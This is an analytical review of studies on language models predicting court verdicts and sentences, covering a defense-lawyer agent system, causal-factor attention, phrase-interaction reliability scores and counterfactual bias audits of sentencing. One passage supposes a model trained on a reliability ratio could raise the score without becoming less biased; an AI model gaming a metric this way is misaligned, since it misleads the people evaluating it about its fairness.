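In one real case, a 76-year-old man who had lost at cards came back with a knife and wounded the defendant. Someone took the knife away, and the defendant pressed a knee on the man's neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived. The man died. At the unlawfulness step, the judge initially answered that the danger had passed once the knife was gone. The judge accepted self-defense after the lawyer pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, and that the defendant had called the police twice.

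For the main test, Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, covering 1,291 guilty and 2,121 acquitted defendants. The table compares OBJECTION with prompts that use the same extraction and the same three steps but no lawyer.

| Model | Innocent convicted, no lawyer | Innocent convicted, OBJECTION | Guilty acquitted, no lawyer | Guilty acquitted, OBJECTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
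| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% | 29.9% | 1.2% | 36.1% |

Qwen and Gemma convicted far fewer innocent defendants and acquitted many more guilty ones. Llama changed in the opposite direction, convicting more innocent people when the system included a defense lawyer than when it didn't. The effect was smaller in two commercial models. OBJECTION lowered the share of innocent Korean defendants convicted from 77% to 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only from 59.7% to 58.5% with GPT-4.1-mini.

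### Better judgment or a higher threshold?

A model that convicts fewer innocent people may have become better at recognizing them, or it may have become less likely to convict anyone. One way to tell is to subtract the percentage of innocent defendants it convicts from the percentage of guilty defendants it convicts. The difference is zero for a model that ignores the facts, however often it convicts.

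For Qwen on the Korean cases, the difference between the conviction rates for guilty and innocent defendants rose from 5.5 to 52.0 percentage points. Greater reluctance to convict would hardly explain that by itself. If Qwen had randomly acquitted enough of the people it used to convict to reach the same 16.7% conviction rate for the innocent, it would have convicted only about 18% of the guilty, whereas OBJECTION convicted 69%.

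The defense role may not explain this result, though. Jeong and Lee also tested Debate-Feedback, in which copies of the model debate the case but none is assigned to the defense. With Qwen, it convicted 94.7% of guilty defendants and 43.0% of innocent ones, a difference of 51.7 points. The two systems distinguished guilty from innocent defendants about equally well, but OBJECTION convicted less often.

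The paper reports a more direct test for Qwen on two of the rewritten Chinese datasets, removing only the lawyer from OBJECTION. On ELAM, with 250 guilty and 250 innocent defendants, adding the lawyer prevented 39 wrongful convictions and caused 49 wrongful acquittals. On CAIL, with 280 of each, it reduced wrongful convictions from 78 to 30 and wrongful acquittals from 104 to 95. Reluctance to convict can't explain the CAIL result by itself, because it wouldn't reduce wrongful acquittals.

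The CAIL result is uncertain, however, because the paper has two sets of figures for what seems to be the same system without a lawyer. The other set has 149 wrongful convictions and 11 wrongful acquittals. Compared with that set, including the lawyer prevents 119 wrongful convictions but adds 84 wrongful acquittals. The paper calls the system in that set a "naive" combination of the extraction and the three steps, but doesn't explain why the results differ so much.

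The lawyer seems to work mostly by changing the threshold. Jeong and Lee likewise write that it "shifts where the decision boundary sits", and they offer a milder version as a way to adjust the balance. With that version, Qwen convicted 58.8% of the innocent Korean defendants.

A higher threshold is legally defensible because criminal courts should acquit when there is reasonable doubt, but that doubt should have a basis in the case. Of Qwen's 404 wrongful acquittals in the Korean cases, 370 happened at the offense step. In about 68% of those 370, the model answered "no" after generating reasoning that the conduct met the definition of the crime.

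Some of the correct acquittals are puzzling too. Most of the innocent defendants were acquitted at the offense step, usually because the evidence was insufficient. The prosecution's allegations don't show how strong its evidence is, yet Qwen acquitted 83% of these defendants, compared with 31% of the guilty. It may have detected real gaps in the accusations. It may also have used the type of charge as a shortcut, because the researchers found the acquittals by searching for terms tied to particular disputes, such as whether an unpaid debt amounts to fraud. Their published list of charges combines guilty and acquitted defendants, so readers can't check whether the two groups faced different charges.

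Outcome leakage is another possibility. In the paper's example of an acquittal, the text states that the victim attacked first and the defendant grappled with him to restrain him. This reads more like a court's findings than an accusation. Jeong and Lee did not mask parts of the texts to find out which words the model used.

If Qwen with OBJECTION made errors at the same rates in the invented court, which rarely acquits, it would score below the program that always convicts. It would acquit about 8 of the 10 innocent defendants but also about 310 of the 990 guilty ones, giving it a macro-F1 of 0.43 against the program's 0.50.

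### Causal graphs of legal factors

Santosh and colleagues listed distractors in human rights cases and trained their model to suppress them. Other remedies instead try to make the model work from legal elements, which are the facts a rule requires. For fraud, these include deception and a loss of property. Liang and colleagues look for the elements in the case texts, build a graph of how they affect the charge, and use the graph to direct the model's attention. They mainly test this on Chinese charges that are easily confused, such as fraud and extortion.

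A keyword program first collects candidate words from the cases. A language model with access to a legal dictionary then removes those that aren't legal elements, including names, places and dates. Another program groups words with similar meanings, such as "steal" and "pilfer", into factors. A statistical algorithm called GFCI examines which factors occur together and draws a graph of possible causal links, but it can't determine the direction of some links.

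The reason can be seen with two factors. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 40 mention forgery (F), 50 mention the acquisition of property (A), and 35 mention both. One can describe these numbers as forgery leading to acquisition, or the other way around:

- F → A: P(F) × P(A | F) = 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.35
- A → F: P(A) × P(F | A) = 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35

Both directions fit the data perfectly. A million more cases would make the estimate of 35% more precise, but wouldn't favor either direction.

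A third factor only sometimes helps in choosing between causal graphs. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are related but become independent once Y is known. Graphs that imply the same independences are called "Markov equivalent", and counts of which factors occur together can't distinguish them. These counts can distinguish X → Y ← Z from the other three, because it implies that X and Z are independent until Y is known, when they become related. Choosing between equivalent graphs requires other information, such as which event came first or what happens when someone changes one of the factors.

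Liang and colleagues get this information from a language model. For each open link, they give it legal texts and ask whether forgery leads to acquisition, acquisition leads to forgery, or neither directly causes the other. The model's answer gets most of the probability, and a small share stays with the alternatives in case it is wrong. Their software then draws a number of graphs at random according to these probabilities and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. In each graph it estimates the effect of a factor T on a charge Y:

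effect = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Here do(T = 1) means making the factor present, rather than observing that it is present. Nobody can do this to a decided case, so the researchers compare cases that have the factor with similar cases that don't.

The last step is to train a classifier based on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training includes a penalty of Σ(aᵢ − gᵢ)², where aᵢ is the classifier's attention to token i and gᵢ is the estimated effect of that token's factor, scaled to the length of the text. This teaches the classifier to attend to words with large estimated effects. Chen and colleagues also adjusted attention, but they used grammatical links between words.

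Liang and colleagues prohibit arrows from charges to facts in the graph, on the principle that facts determine judgments. This rule is questionable because, like the diagram of Chen and colleagues, it doesn't allow for outcome leakage. The method can therefore mistake a word that reveals the outcome for a cause of the charge. The language model may remove some of these words at the start, but a word can have a legal meaning and still reveal the outcome.

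The method was 89.3% accurate on the similar charges, compared with 88.8% for the best of the other models and 86.2% for Chen and colleagues' attention method. When the researchers replaced the links the language model had chosen with the same number of random ones, accuracy fell for all five groups of charges. This is good evidence that the language model's choices contain useful information.

Liang and colleagues also tested the estimated effects. Replacing a factor with random noise reduced its effect to almost zero, while adding a random variable to the graph or using only some of the cases barely changed the estimates. These are sensible checks for statistical flukes, but a stock phrase that always accompanied a certain charge would pass all of them. They measured only the trained classifier's accuracy, not its reliance on irrelevant text. They mention Chen and colleagues' punctuation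 experiments as a reason for their work but did not run similar tests on their own classifier.

### Disputed issues and shorter texts

In civil cases, the parties often agree on most of the facts, and the judge only has to resolve what they dispute. FocalJudge, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, directs the model to the disputed issue. This could keep a model from using irrelevant text, provided that the description of the issue doesn't suggest an answer. For example, "whether the tenant paid the rent" is a neutral description, unlike "whether the tenant's late excuse can be accepted."

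Accuracy alone can't show whether a model relies on the disputed fact. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) criticizes existing benchmarks for grading only the final order. They don't check, for example, whether a model that rejects an insurance claim considered the conditions of the policy. One could measure reliance as in *Which Changes Matter?*, by comparing the effect of editing undisputed details, which shouldn't change the result, with the effect of editing the disputed fact.

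*ZipLJP* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes text from the facts of a case before passing them to a language model. It converts each sentence of the facts and each criminal provision into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then keeps the 20% of sentences most similar to the provisions. The language model predicts the charge, the statute and the prison term from those sentences.

Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on the shortened texts named the right charge 91.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the full texts. The dataset consisted of long Chinese cases with several defendants, where a model can also attribute one person's acts to another. Leaving out irrelevant text probably doesn't explain the gain, because Lou and colleagues got similarly good results whenever they kept more than 20% of the sentences, even when they kept them all. Other parts of the method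 may be responsible, such as the fixed sentence with blanks that the model learns to complete. Shortening the texts did save computing time and memory.

One experiment in the study comes closer to measuring reliance. When Lou and colleagues removed the 20% or 60% of the model's input text most similar to the provisions, performance fell, so the removed sentences contained useful information. But this doesn't show that the model ignores irrelevant words in the sentences it normally receives, and Lou and colleagues didn't compare the result with removing the same amount of text at random.

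Two related studies also rely on performance as evidence. *RLJP* (2025) expresses the conditions for a judgment as formal logical rules. It did better than a competing method on the longest 5% of cases and concludes that the rules reduce interference from redundant information. The result is consistent with that explanation, but longer cases also differ in other ways. *Less is More* (2026) shortens long cases using legal knowledge and reports better predictions at lower cost on four datasets from several jurisdictions.

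Selecting sentences by their similarity to criminal provisions could also make guilty bias worse. The provisions describe what an offender does, so the software will tend to keep sentences that describe the alleged crime and may drop one saying that the defendant was at work in another town. Even the full texts can be one-sided. An example in Lou and colleagues' paper ends with the prosecutor asking the court to convict the defendant and punish him more heavily as a repeat offender. Their other dataset, CAIL2018, contains only convictions, so a method that discarded every alibi would lose no accuracy on it.

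## Assault and robbery cases: scoring which phrases a language model combines

In a case with several defendants, a model may name the correct charge for one person because of what somebody else did, and its accuracy score won't reveal the mistake. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied Legal-BERT, tried to measure how much models do this in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* They split a model's confidence in a verdict into numerical contributions from phrases and combinations of phrases, and asked legal experts which phrases should count. By their measure, more than half of what drove the verdicts was unacceptable, even when the verdict was correct.

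The main example is a Chinese criminal case with the names changed. One morning in December 2013, Andy and Bob deceived Charlie, and the three of them argued. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, injuring him slightly. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. In the study, the correct charge for Andy is assault, called intentional injury in Chinese law.

### Ten phrases, 1,024 versions

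The method needs a number for how strongly a model favors a verdict. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Chen and colleagues convert the probability of each token in the verdict to log-odds and add these up:

v(x) = Σₜ ln( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) )

Here x is the prompt, and pₜ is the probability of the verdict's t-th token, given the prompt and the verdict's earlier tokens. A one-token verdict with a probability of 0.5 scores zero, and raising the score by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

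Two senior lawyers then choose ten informative phrases from the case. For the assault case these are "morning", "had an argument", "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured", "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death". Each phrase can be visible or masked, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and the model computes a score for the same verdict in each one. The software masks a phrase by replacing the numbers that represent its tokens with fixed values. The rest of the text, including the names, stays visible in every version.

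The Legal-BERT study masked one word at a time, which can't detect a fact that the text states twice. Masking every combination of phrases can, but the number of versions doubles with each added phrase, so twenty phrases would take more than a million. Chen and colleagues reply that a "phrase" can be a whole sentence or paragraph, and that ten to twelve are usually enough.

### AND and OR interactions

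The method uses the 1,024 scores to calculate "interactions", which are numbers attached to sets of phrases. An AND interaction contributes to the score only if every phrase in its set is visible, and an OR interaction contributes if at least one is. The preprint of the study, *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), illustrates AND interactions with "legal person", a technical term that covers companies, a meaning neither word has alone. Its example of an OR interaction is a man who "robbed and assaulted" a passerby, where either verb points to guilt.

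For a set of phrases S, the formulas are

I_AND(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_AND(T)

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_OR(N∖T)

Both sums run over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| is the number of phrases in S, N is the full set of ten phrases, and N∖T is the phrases in N that are not in T. v_AND(T) and v_OR(T) are two parts of the score that the model gives when only the phrases in T are visible. The alternating signs remove what smaller sets already account for.

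The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two phrases and only AND interactions. Suppose the score is 0 with both phrases masked, 1 with only phrase a visible, 0.5 with only phrase b visible, and 2 with both visible. Then:

- I(a) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I(b) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
- I(a, b) = 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

The last number is the extra effect of having both phrases, beyond what each adds separately.

OR interactions shorten the description when phrases are interchangeable. If either of two phrases raises the score to 1 and having both adds nothing, describing this takes three AND effects (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR effect of 1. An algorithm searches for the split of each score between AND and OR interactions that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. The researchers then discard effects below a small threshold and call the rest "salient".

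### Relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases

Sixteen people labelled the ten phrases in each case by majority vote. The study's main text describes them as legal experts and volunteers. They included two master's students in international law and three people with more than eight years' experience as criminal trial judges.

A relevant phrase is closely related to the judgment or contributes to it directly, such as "bit" when the question is about Andy. An irrelevant phrase, such as "morning", is not a direct reason for the judgment. A forbidden phrase is sensitive but misleading, usually because it describes someone else's conduct. "With a shovel" is forbidden when the question is about Andy, but would be relevant if the question were about Bob.

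The labels divide the interactions into reliable and unreliable effects. An AND interaction is reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR interaction is split evenly among its phrases, and only the shares of relevant phrases are reliable. The main measure is then

reliable ratio = total strength of reliable effects / total strength of all salient effects

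where strength means absolute value, so negative effects count as much as positive ones. If phrase a in the example above is relevant and phrase b is forbidden, only the effect of a alone is reliable, and the ratio is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2. If b were merely irrelevant, the joint effect would count as reliable too, and the ratio would be 3/4.

The labellers mostly agreed. For Andy, all sixteen marked "with a shovel" and "injuring" as forbidden, fifteen marked "death", and thirteen marked "hit". They agreed much more than the two specialists who marked words in Strasbourg judgments, but those judgments were hard, and here experts had chosen simple, uncontroversial cases.

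The labels in the assault case are based on the assumption that Andy and Bob acted separately, but the text given to the model doesn't include this. The two deceived the same man and then attacked him on the same occasion. Many legal systems hold each participant in a joint attack responsible for what the others do, and under such a rule Bob's blow could be relevant to Andy's charge.

### Results on five datasets

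Chen and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are general-purpose models. SaulLM-7B-Instruct was trained on English-language legal texts, and BAI-Law-13B on Chinese ones. The English material came from the European Court of Human Rights cases in LexGLUE and from a LegalBench task on identifying whether a layperson's post raises a criminal law issue. The Chinese cases came from CAIL2018, LeCaRD and LEVEN. The researchers tested the general-purpose models on all five tasks and each legal model on the tasks in its own language, using 100 cases per task.

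On these tasks, unreliable effects made up over half of the total strength of all effects. The paper calls this "over half of interactions", but one large effect can outweigh many small ones in this ratio. Ratios for the individual criminal cases in the paper range from about 30% to 87%.

The researchers had removed details that didn't matter to the judgment from those individual cases and kept only cases the model had judged correctly. In some, they had also inserted emotional words or an occupation to see whether the model would react. This is a reasonable way to look for flaws, but it doesn't show how much unreliable effects matter in an unedited case file.

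The ratio depends on how many relevant phrases there are, so it also has to be compared with a baseline. The table shows what the ratio would be if a model treated all ten phrases alike, first if all its effects came from single phrases and then if they all came from AND pairs. The last column shows the measured ratio for SaulLM. The second case is another assault, in which Andy punches Bob into a coma.

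| Case | Relevant / irrelevant / forbidden | Single phrases | AND pairs | SaulLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe and shovel | 4 / 2 / 4 | 40% | 31% | 41.5% |
| Punch | 4 / 6 / 0 | 40% | 67% | 76.9% |
| Robbery | 3 / 7 / 0 | 30% | 53% | 81% to 84% |

SaulLM did better than an indiscriminate model on the two cases that describe only one side's crimes, but about the same on the case with a second attacker. This fits the idea that the model has trouble tracking who did what, which is a more specific problem than "over half unreliable" suggests. However, these are only three cases, and Chen and colleagues don't compare the averages for the five datasets with any such baseline.

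They report two more patterns. The models relied mostly on interactions between few phrases, and positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. They measure cancellation as

1 − ( |Σ I_AND| + |Σ I_OR| ) / ( Σ |I_AND| + Σ |I_OR| )

This percentage is 0 if all the effects within each type push in the same direction. It was between 63% and 98% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 30% for SaulLM on the Strasbourg cases. According to the paper, more reliable large models typically show less cancellation, but SaulLM, which had the lowest figure, is the smallest of the four models.

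A sensible rule can also produce cancellation, which the paper interprets as ambiguity or noise in the model's judgment. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 once at least two of three witness statements are visible. In terms of AND interactions, each pair of statements has an effect of 1, and the set of all three has an effect of 1 − 3 = −2, to correct for counting three pairs. The total strength is 5 and the net effect is 1, so cancellation is 80%. Adding OR interactions can't bring the total strength below 5.

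Heavy cancellation also changes what the reliable ratio measures. At 78% cancellation, a typical value in the study, the total strength is at least 4.5 times the net effect on the verdict, so most of the strength being graded belongs to effects that offset each other.

### Andy's axe and Bob's shovel

In the assault case, SaulLM's score for "Assault" rested partly on the right phrases. "Slightly injured" added 0.47 and "bit" added 0.33. An OR interaction between the two added another 0.10. The effects of Bob's acts were larger:

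- "with a shovel": +0.93
- "injuring": +0.19
- "death": −1.04

BAI-Law, which read the Chinese text, had a similar pattern with smaller numbers. "Slightly injured" added 0.33 to the score for intentional injury, "bit" added 0.17, and "death" subtracted 0.43. BAI-Law's reliable ratio was 44.5%, compared with 41.5% for SaulLM.

Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM tends to memorize words, such as the names of weapons, together with verdicts, without working out who did what. The best evidence is the shovel, where an effect of 0.93 multiplies the odds of "Assault" by about 2.5 even though Andy never held the shovel.

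The effect of "death" is harder to interpret. A death makes a charge such as murder or manslaughter more likely and "Assault" less likely. With the other phrases masked, the input still shows that Andy and Bob each did something to Charlie and that Charlie died, so it seems sensible for the model to be less confident that Andy's charge is only assault.

It also matters that the three effects almost cancel, since 0.93 + 0.19 − 1.04 = 0.08. The reliable ratio counts them as 2.16 points of unreliable strength, although together they hardly moved the score. (Bob's acts also appear in larger sets, whose effects come on top of this.)

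An ideal reader would get a poor ratio too. Imagine a model that uses three phrases: Andy's attack, the death, and Bob's blow with the shovel. Seeing Andy's attack raises its score for "Assault" by 1. Seeing the death lowers the score by 1, because Andy may have killed Charlie. Seeing Bob's blow as well restores that point, because the blow explains the death. The AND effects are:

- Andy's attack: 1
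- the death: −1
- the death and Bob's blow: +1

With the full text, this model's score is 1, the same as if the text mentioned neither the death nor Bob's blow. The model correctly does not attribute the death to Andy. Yet its reliable ratio is 1/3, because both effects that involve the death contain forbidden phrases. The rule that forbidden phrases must not influence the verdict makes sense for the final answer, but applying it to every intermediate effect penalizes a model for ruling Andy out as the killer.

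Asking the same model about Bob would test more directly whether it keeps track of who did what. If it does, the shovel should matter more for Bob's charge and the bite less. One could also swap the two names throughout the text and check whether the verdicts swap too. Scoring the ten phrases can't test this because "Andy" and "Bob" are part of the fixed background, so an effect listed under "bit" alone may already depend on the model having connected the bite with Andy.

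### A judge, a volunteer and a programmer

The robbery case tests a different forbidden influence, the victim's identity. Andy is walking home alone late on a Wednesday night after a day's work. Two men with a knife follow him on a dark road and rob him. Only Andy's occupation varies, and the labellers unanimously marked it as irrelevant.

SaulLM identified the men's crime as robbery when Andy was a judge, but answered "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer. The second answer is wrong, since the text says that the men robbed him. "Lawyer" and "policeman" gave the same answer as "judge", while "programmer" gave the same answer as "volunteer". This is the clearest result in the study because it shows, without any theory of interactions, that changing one irrelevant word can change the answer.

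Chen and colleagues attribute the change to interactions that contain the occupation. "A judge" by itself added 0.19 to the score for robbery. The combination of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" added 0.22 for the judge and only 0.06 for the volunteer. This looks like a good explanation until one includes the other occupations:

| Occupation | Effect alone | Effect with "a day's work" and "belongings" | SaulLM's answer |
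|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.19 | 0.22 | Robbery |
| Policeman | 0.16 | 0.20 | Robbery |
| Lawyer | 0.13 | at most 0.19 | Robbery |
| Programmer | 0.20 | 0.22 | Not mentioned |

"A programmer" supported a finding of robbery as much as "a judge" did, and more than "a lawyer" did, but the model still answered "Not mentioned" for the programmer, so these effects don't explain why the answer changed. This is probably because the method measures only the score for "Robbery", while the model's answer also depends on the score for "Not mentioned". An occupation can change the answer by raising the "Not mentioned" score without lowering the "Robbery" score. Breaking down the difference between the two scores would have addressed this.

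The reliable ratio also fails to reveal the problem. It was 81.4% in one of the judge and volunteer versions and 84.0% in the other, although one answer was right and the other wrong. The combination of "a judge", "a day's work" and "belongings" counts as a reliable effect because it contains the relevant phrase "belongings" and no forbidden one. It would have counted as unreliable if the labellers had marked the occupation as forbidden, as they did with Bob's acts.

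This flaw would matter more if developers used the ratio in training. Chen and colleagues suggest, but don't test, giving extra weight to training cases where a model is right but has a low ratio, or rewarding a high ratio during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could improve its ratio by always using the victim's occupation in combination with "robbed", without becoming less biased.

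It is also doubtful that the occupation effects reflect prejudice. In the lawyer version, the neutral phrase "a day's work" added 0.62 to the robbery score, nearly five times as much as "a lawyer". SaulLM may have been close to the boundary between two answers, where almost any change of wording could change its answer. BAI-Law answered "robbery" for all five occupations, though "a judge" added 0.29 to its score and "a policeman" added 0.11. In a theft case where the occupation was the defendant's, SaulLM answered "Larceny" for a lawyer and "Theft" for a programmer, but these are much the same offense. A few rewritten stories can show that an occupation sometimes affects a model's output, but measuring a bias requires many cases.

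### Does an exact match make the explanation faithful?

The study's main argument for trusting its interactions is a theorem that, for each of the 1,024 masked versions of a case, the effects that apply to that version add up to the model's score for it.

The theorem is correct, but it is a fact of algebra and holds for any set of scores. In the two-phrase example, suppose the score with both phrases visible is any number z. The joint effect is then z − 1.5, and the sum is 1 + 0.5 + (z − 1.5) = z. If the 1,024 scores were random numbers, the interactions would still match them perfectly. An exact match therefore can't show that the model computes its answer from these interactions. Chen and colleagues are fairly careful here, and write that the theorem "partially guarantees" their interpretation.

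The rest of the case for it depends on sparsity. Random scores would produce many sizeable effects. If a few effects reproduce all the scores, they are at least a compact summary of how the model responds to masking. The paper reports that only about 0.5% of interactions are salient, which would be about ten of the 2,048 possible in each case. The preprint reports that a model usually has 100 to 200 salient interactions.

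Figures for the punch case suggest that the weaker interactions aren't negligible. SaulLM's 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078, for a total of about 3.9, while the other 1,998 averaged 0.005, for a total of about 10. Many of the weak interactions may cancel each other out, but that isn't a good reason to exclude them, because the reliable ratio counts strong interactions even when they cancel.

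The paper cites a separate mathematical result that interactions will be sparse under three conditions. First, high-order derivatives of the model's output must be zero, which roughly means that very large combinations of phrases have no effect of their own. Second, the model must work well on masked texts and be more confident when less is masked. Third, its confidence must not fall sharply under masking. The study doesn't test whether legal models meet these conditions, and the effect of −1.04 for revealing the word "death" seems to conflict with the second condition.

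At least five of the ten phrases are masked in 638 of the 1,024 versions, so the results depend partly on how the model handles incomplete text. The AND formula calculates a single phrase's effect by comparing a version that shows only that phrase with one that shows none of the ten. The 0.93 for "with a shovel" therefore describes how SaulLM handles a text with almost all of its content missing. The phrase's effect in the complete text may be different. In the two-phrase example, phrase b has an effect of 0.5 by itself, but removing it from the full text lowers the score by 1.

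The researchers trained the substitute values for masked phrases to make the interactions as sparse as possible. Sparsity is supposed to be evidence that the interactions reflect the model's own logic, but some of it may come from the choice of substitute values.

Even with the masks fixed, the same scores can have more than one equally short description. The two-phrase scores of 0, 1, 0.5 and 2 fit both of these:

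- a: 1; b: 0.5; a AND b: 0.5
- a: 0.5; a AND b: 1; a OR b: 0.5

Each has three effects with a total strength of 2, so nothing in the procedure favors either one. If a is relevant and b is forbidden, the first gives a reliable ratio of 50% and the second gives 37.5% (0.5 for a plus half of the OR effect, divided by 2). Real scores for ten phrases may leave less freedom of this kind, but the study doesn't report how much its ratios depend on the choice.

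The interactions are still useful as a systematic record of how a score responds to masking, and a large effect from a phrase about another person's weapon is a good reason to investigate further. But calling the interactions the model's "inference patterns" goes beyond the evidence.

### One-word answers from small models

Chen and colleagues say the preference for small sets of phrases challenges the assumption that language models are capable of long chains of reasoning. Their experiments can't support this claim, because the models had no opportunity to reason. The published prompt for the criminal cases asks what crime the defendant committed, requests the charge in one word, and ends with "The specific charge is", so the next token is the verdict. The scoring formula doesn't allow for reasoning either, since it covers only the tokens of the verdict.

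DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is judged here without time to reason, although its developers trained it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Base has had no training to follow instructions. The prompt also presupposes that the defendant committed a crime, so it can't be used to test whether a model would acquit.

Small sets of phrases aren't necessarily a sign of shallow reading. In the robbery case, the word "robbed" is nearly enough to determine the charge, and a lawyer would hardly need to combine six phrases. The experts had picked simple cases, so one should expect the sets to be small.

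It is unclear whether the findings apply to current models. The four models in the study are small and, as of late 2026, fairly old. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't use it on commercial systems. It could be used on capable open models, but the results might differ. A model that only associates weapons with charges seems unlikely to write assessments like those Raina and colleagues got from GPT-5.4, although their study could examine only what the model wrote.

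One could combine the two approaches by letting an open model reason before each verdict and masking phrases in the facts as before. The model's reasoning would vary between versions and between repeated runs of the same version, so the score would have to be an average over runs. With 20 runs for each of the 1,024 versions, a single case would require 20,480 answers. That is a lot of computation, but feasible. Testing only the full text with and without Bob's acts would require 40 answers.

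## Who the parties are: identity, status and dialect

A single example, such as the robbery in which SaulLM's answer depended on the victim's occupation, can't show how often a person's identity affects a model's answers or whom this harms. To find out, researchers use counterfactual tests, in which they change one attribute of a party in many cases, keep the legally relevant facts the same, and compare the verdicts or sentences. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a similar design to vary how sympathetic the defendant is.

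### Inconsistency and bias

Three common measures are the flip rate (the share of cases in which the answer changes), the average change in the sentence, and a significance test of whether the changes favor one group more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two models sentence ten men, and then sentence them again after the word "male" becomes "female" in each case:

| | Changes in months | Cases changed | Average change |
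|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +12, +6, −6, −12, and six zeros | 40% | 0 |
| Model B | +6, +6, and eight zeros | 20% | +1.2 |

Model A is less consistent than Model B, but it isn't biased for or against women on average. It still treats some individuals unfairly by giving them an extra year because of an irrelevant word. An average of zero can also hide two opposite biases, for example if a model is harsher on women who commit violent crimes and more lenient on women who steal.

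Model B may be biased against women, but two changes are weak evidence, because they would go in the same direction half the time by chance. If 20 sentences changed and 15 went the same way, the evidence would be stronger, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a flip rate has to be compared with the rate for identical or trivially edited texts.

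### When the law allows an attribute to count

If changing a party's attribute changes the sentence a model gives the defendant, that is an error only if the attribute should have made no difference. Race and ethnicity fairly clearly should make none, since hardly any legal system openly lets a court punish someone more heavily because of them. Even so, a party's identity can be one of the facts a prosecutor has to prove, such as the victim's religion in a hate crime case.

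Age and prior convictions don't show that a person committed the crime, but a court can often consider them when it decides the sentence. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *LLMs on Trial*, their audit of Chinese criminal cases. Chinese law has special rules for defendants under 18 and over 75, so they excluded those defendants from the age comparison. They also excluded crimes by officials, such as bribery, from the tests of occupation and education, because a defendant's position can be legally relevant in those cases.

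The same attribute can have conflicting lawful uses. Youth may be a reason for leniency, but it may also predict reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study of risk assessments in Virginia, which found that strictly following the algorithm would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other defendants'.

Other attributes have no legal weight but correlate with something that does. Higher courts tend to hear more serious cases, so a higher court predicts a longer sentence. The level of the court should not improve a model's prediction if the model already has all the facts that make a case serious, but it is evidence about any that are missing, much as the respondent state can be in Strasbourg cases. A judge, however, has to find out the missing facts rather than infer them from the level of the court.

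### Sixteen models as Chinese judges

Hu and colleagues started with 1,100 criminal judgments and 65 attributes with a total of 161 possible values. Combining every judgment with every value gives 177,100 texts. The attributes describe the defendant, the victim, the defense lawyer, the prosecutor, the judge, or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. Each text contains a stock sentence such as "Defendant is female", and the researchers instructed the models to follow that sentence if the rest of the case contradicted it.

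Each model was prompted to act as a judge who knows Chinese law and to output only the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months. The 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025. Most were small or medium-sized, though DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters. The main test used 15 of them at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes output least random.

To estimate the effect of an attribute, the researchers fitted this equation:

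ln(months + 1) = α × attribute + a constant for each case

The attribute is 1 if, for example, the defendant is female and 0 if the defendant is male. Each case has its own constant, so the equation compares a case only with altered copies of itself. Because the equation uses a logarithm, α is roughly the proportional change in sentence length. For Gemini Flash 1.5, α was 0.108 for female defendants, so a 60-month sentence for a man would become about 67 months for a woman.

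The paper's list of significant effects (p < 0.1) omits some models and labels, but it includes these:

| Change in the text | Models giving longer sentences | Models giving shorter sentences | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female defendant, not male | 6 | 3 | +11% |
| Ethnic minority defendant, not Han Chinese | 2 | 6 | −13% |
| Defendant without savings, not with a million yuan | 1 | 8 | −12% |
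| High court, not primary court | 11 | 0 | +10% |
| Detention or similar measures before trial | 8 | 1 | +10% |

In Hu and colleagues' list, six of nine models treated women more harshly than men, although the paper says that models which react to the defendant's gender generally treat women more leniently, as human judges do. The same six models gave shorter sentences to ethnic minorities. This overlap could come from how the prompts were built rather than from separate biases about women and minorities, but the paper doesn't examine this.

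The effects of court level and pretrial detention are more uniform. They look like shortcuts learned from real cases, where both accompany serious crimes. The models were told that no sentencing factors existed beyond those in the prompt, so they had no good reason to infer undisclosed facts from the court level.

Some effects have no plausible legal explanation. LFM 7B's sentences were about 40% shorter when the presiding judge in the text had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan. Chinese judgments don't normally report a judge's savings, so the model is very unlikely to have learned this from them.

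With 96 comparisons per model and a threshold of p < 0.1, about ten effects should be significant by chance. The models had between 12 and 39 significant effects, and for 14 of the 15 models the number was too high to be explained by chance. The exception, LFM 40B, resembles Model A. LFM 40B changed its answer in 59% of cases, the highest rate of any model (the median was 17%), but had only 12 significant effects. These percentages include any random changes in the answers that would have occurred even if the text had stayed the same.

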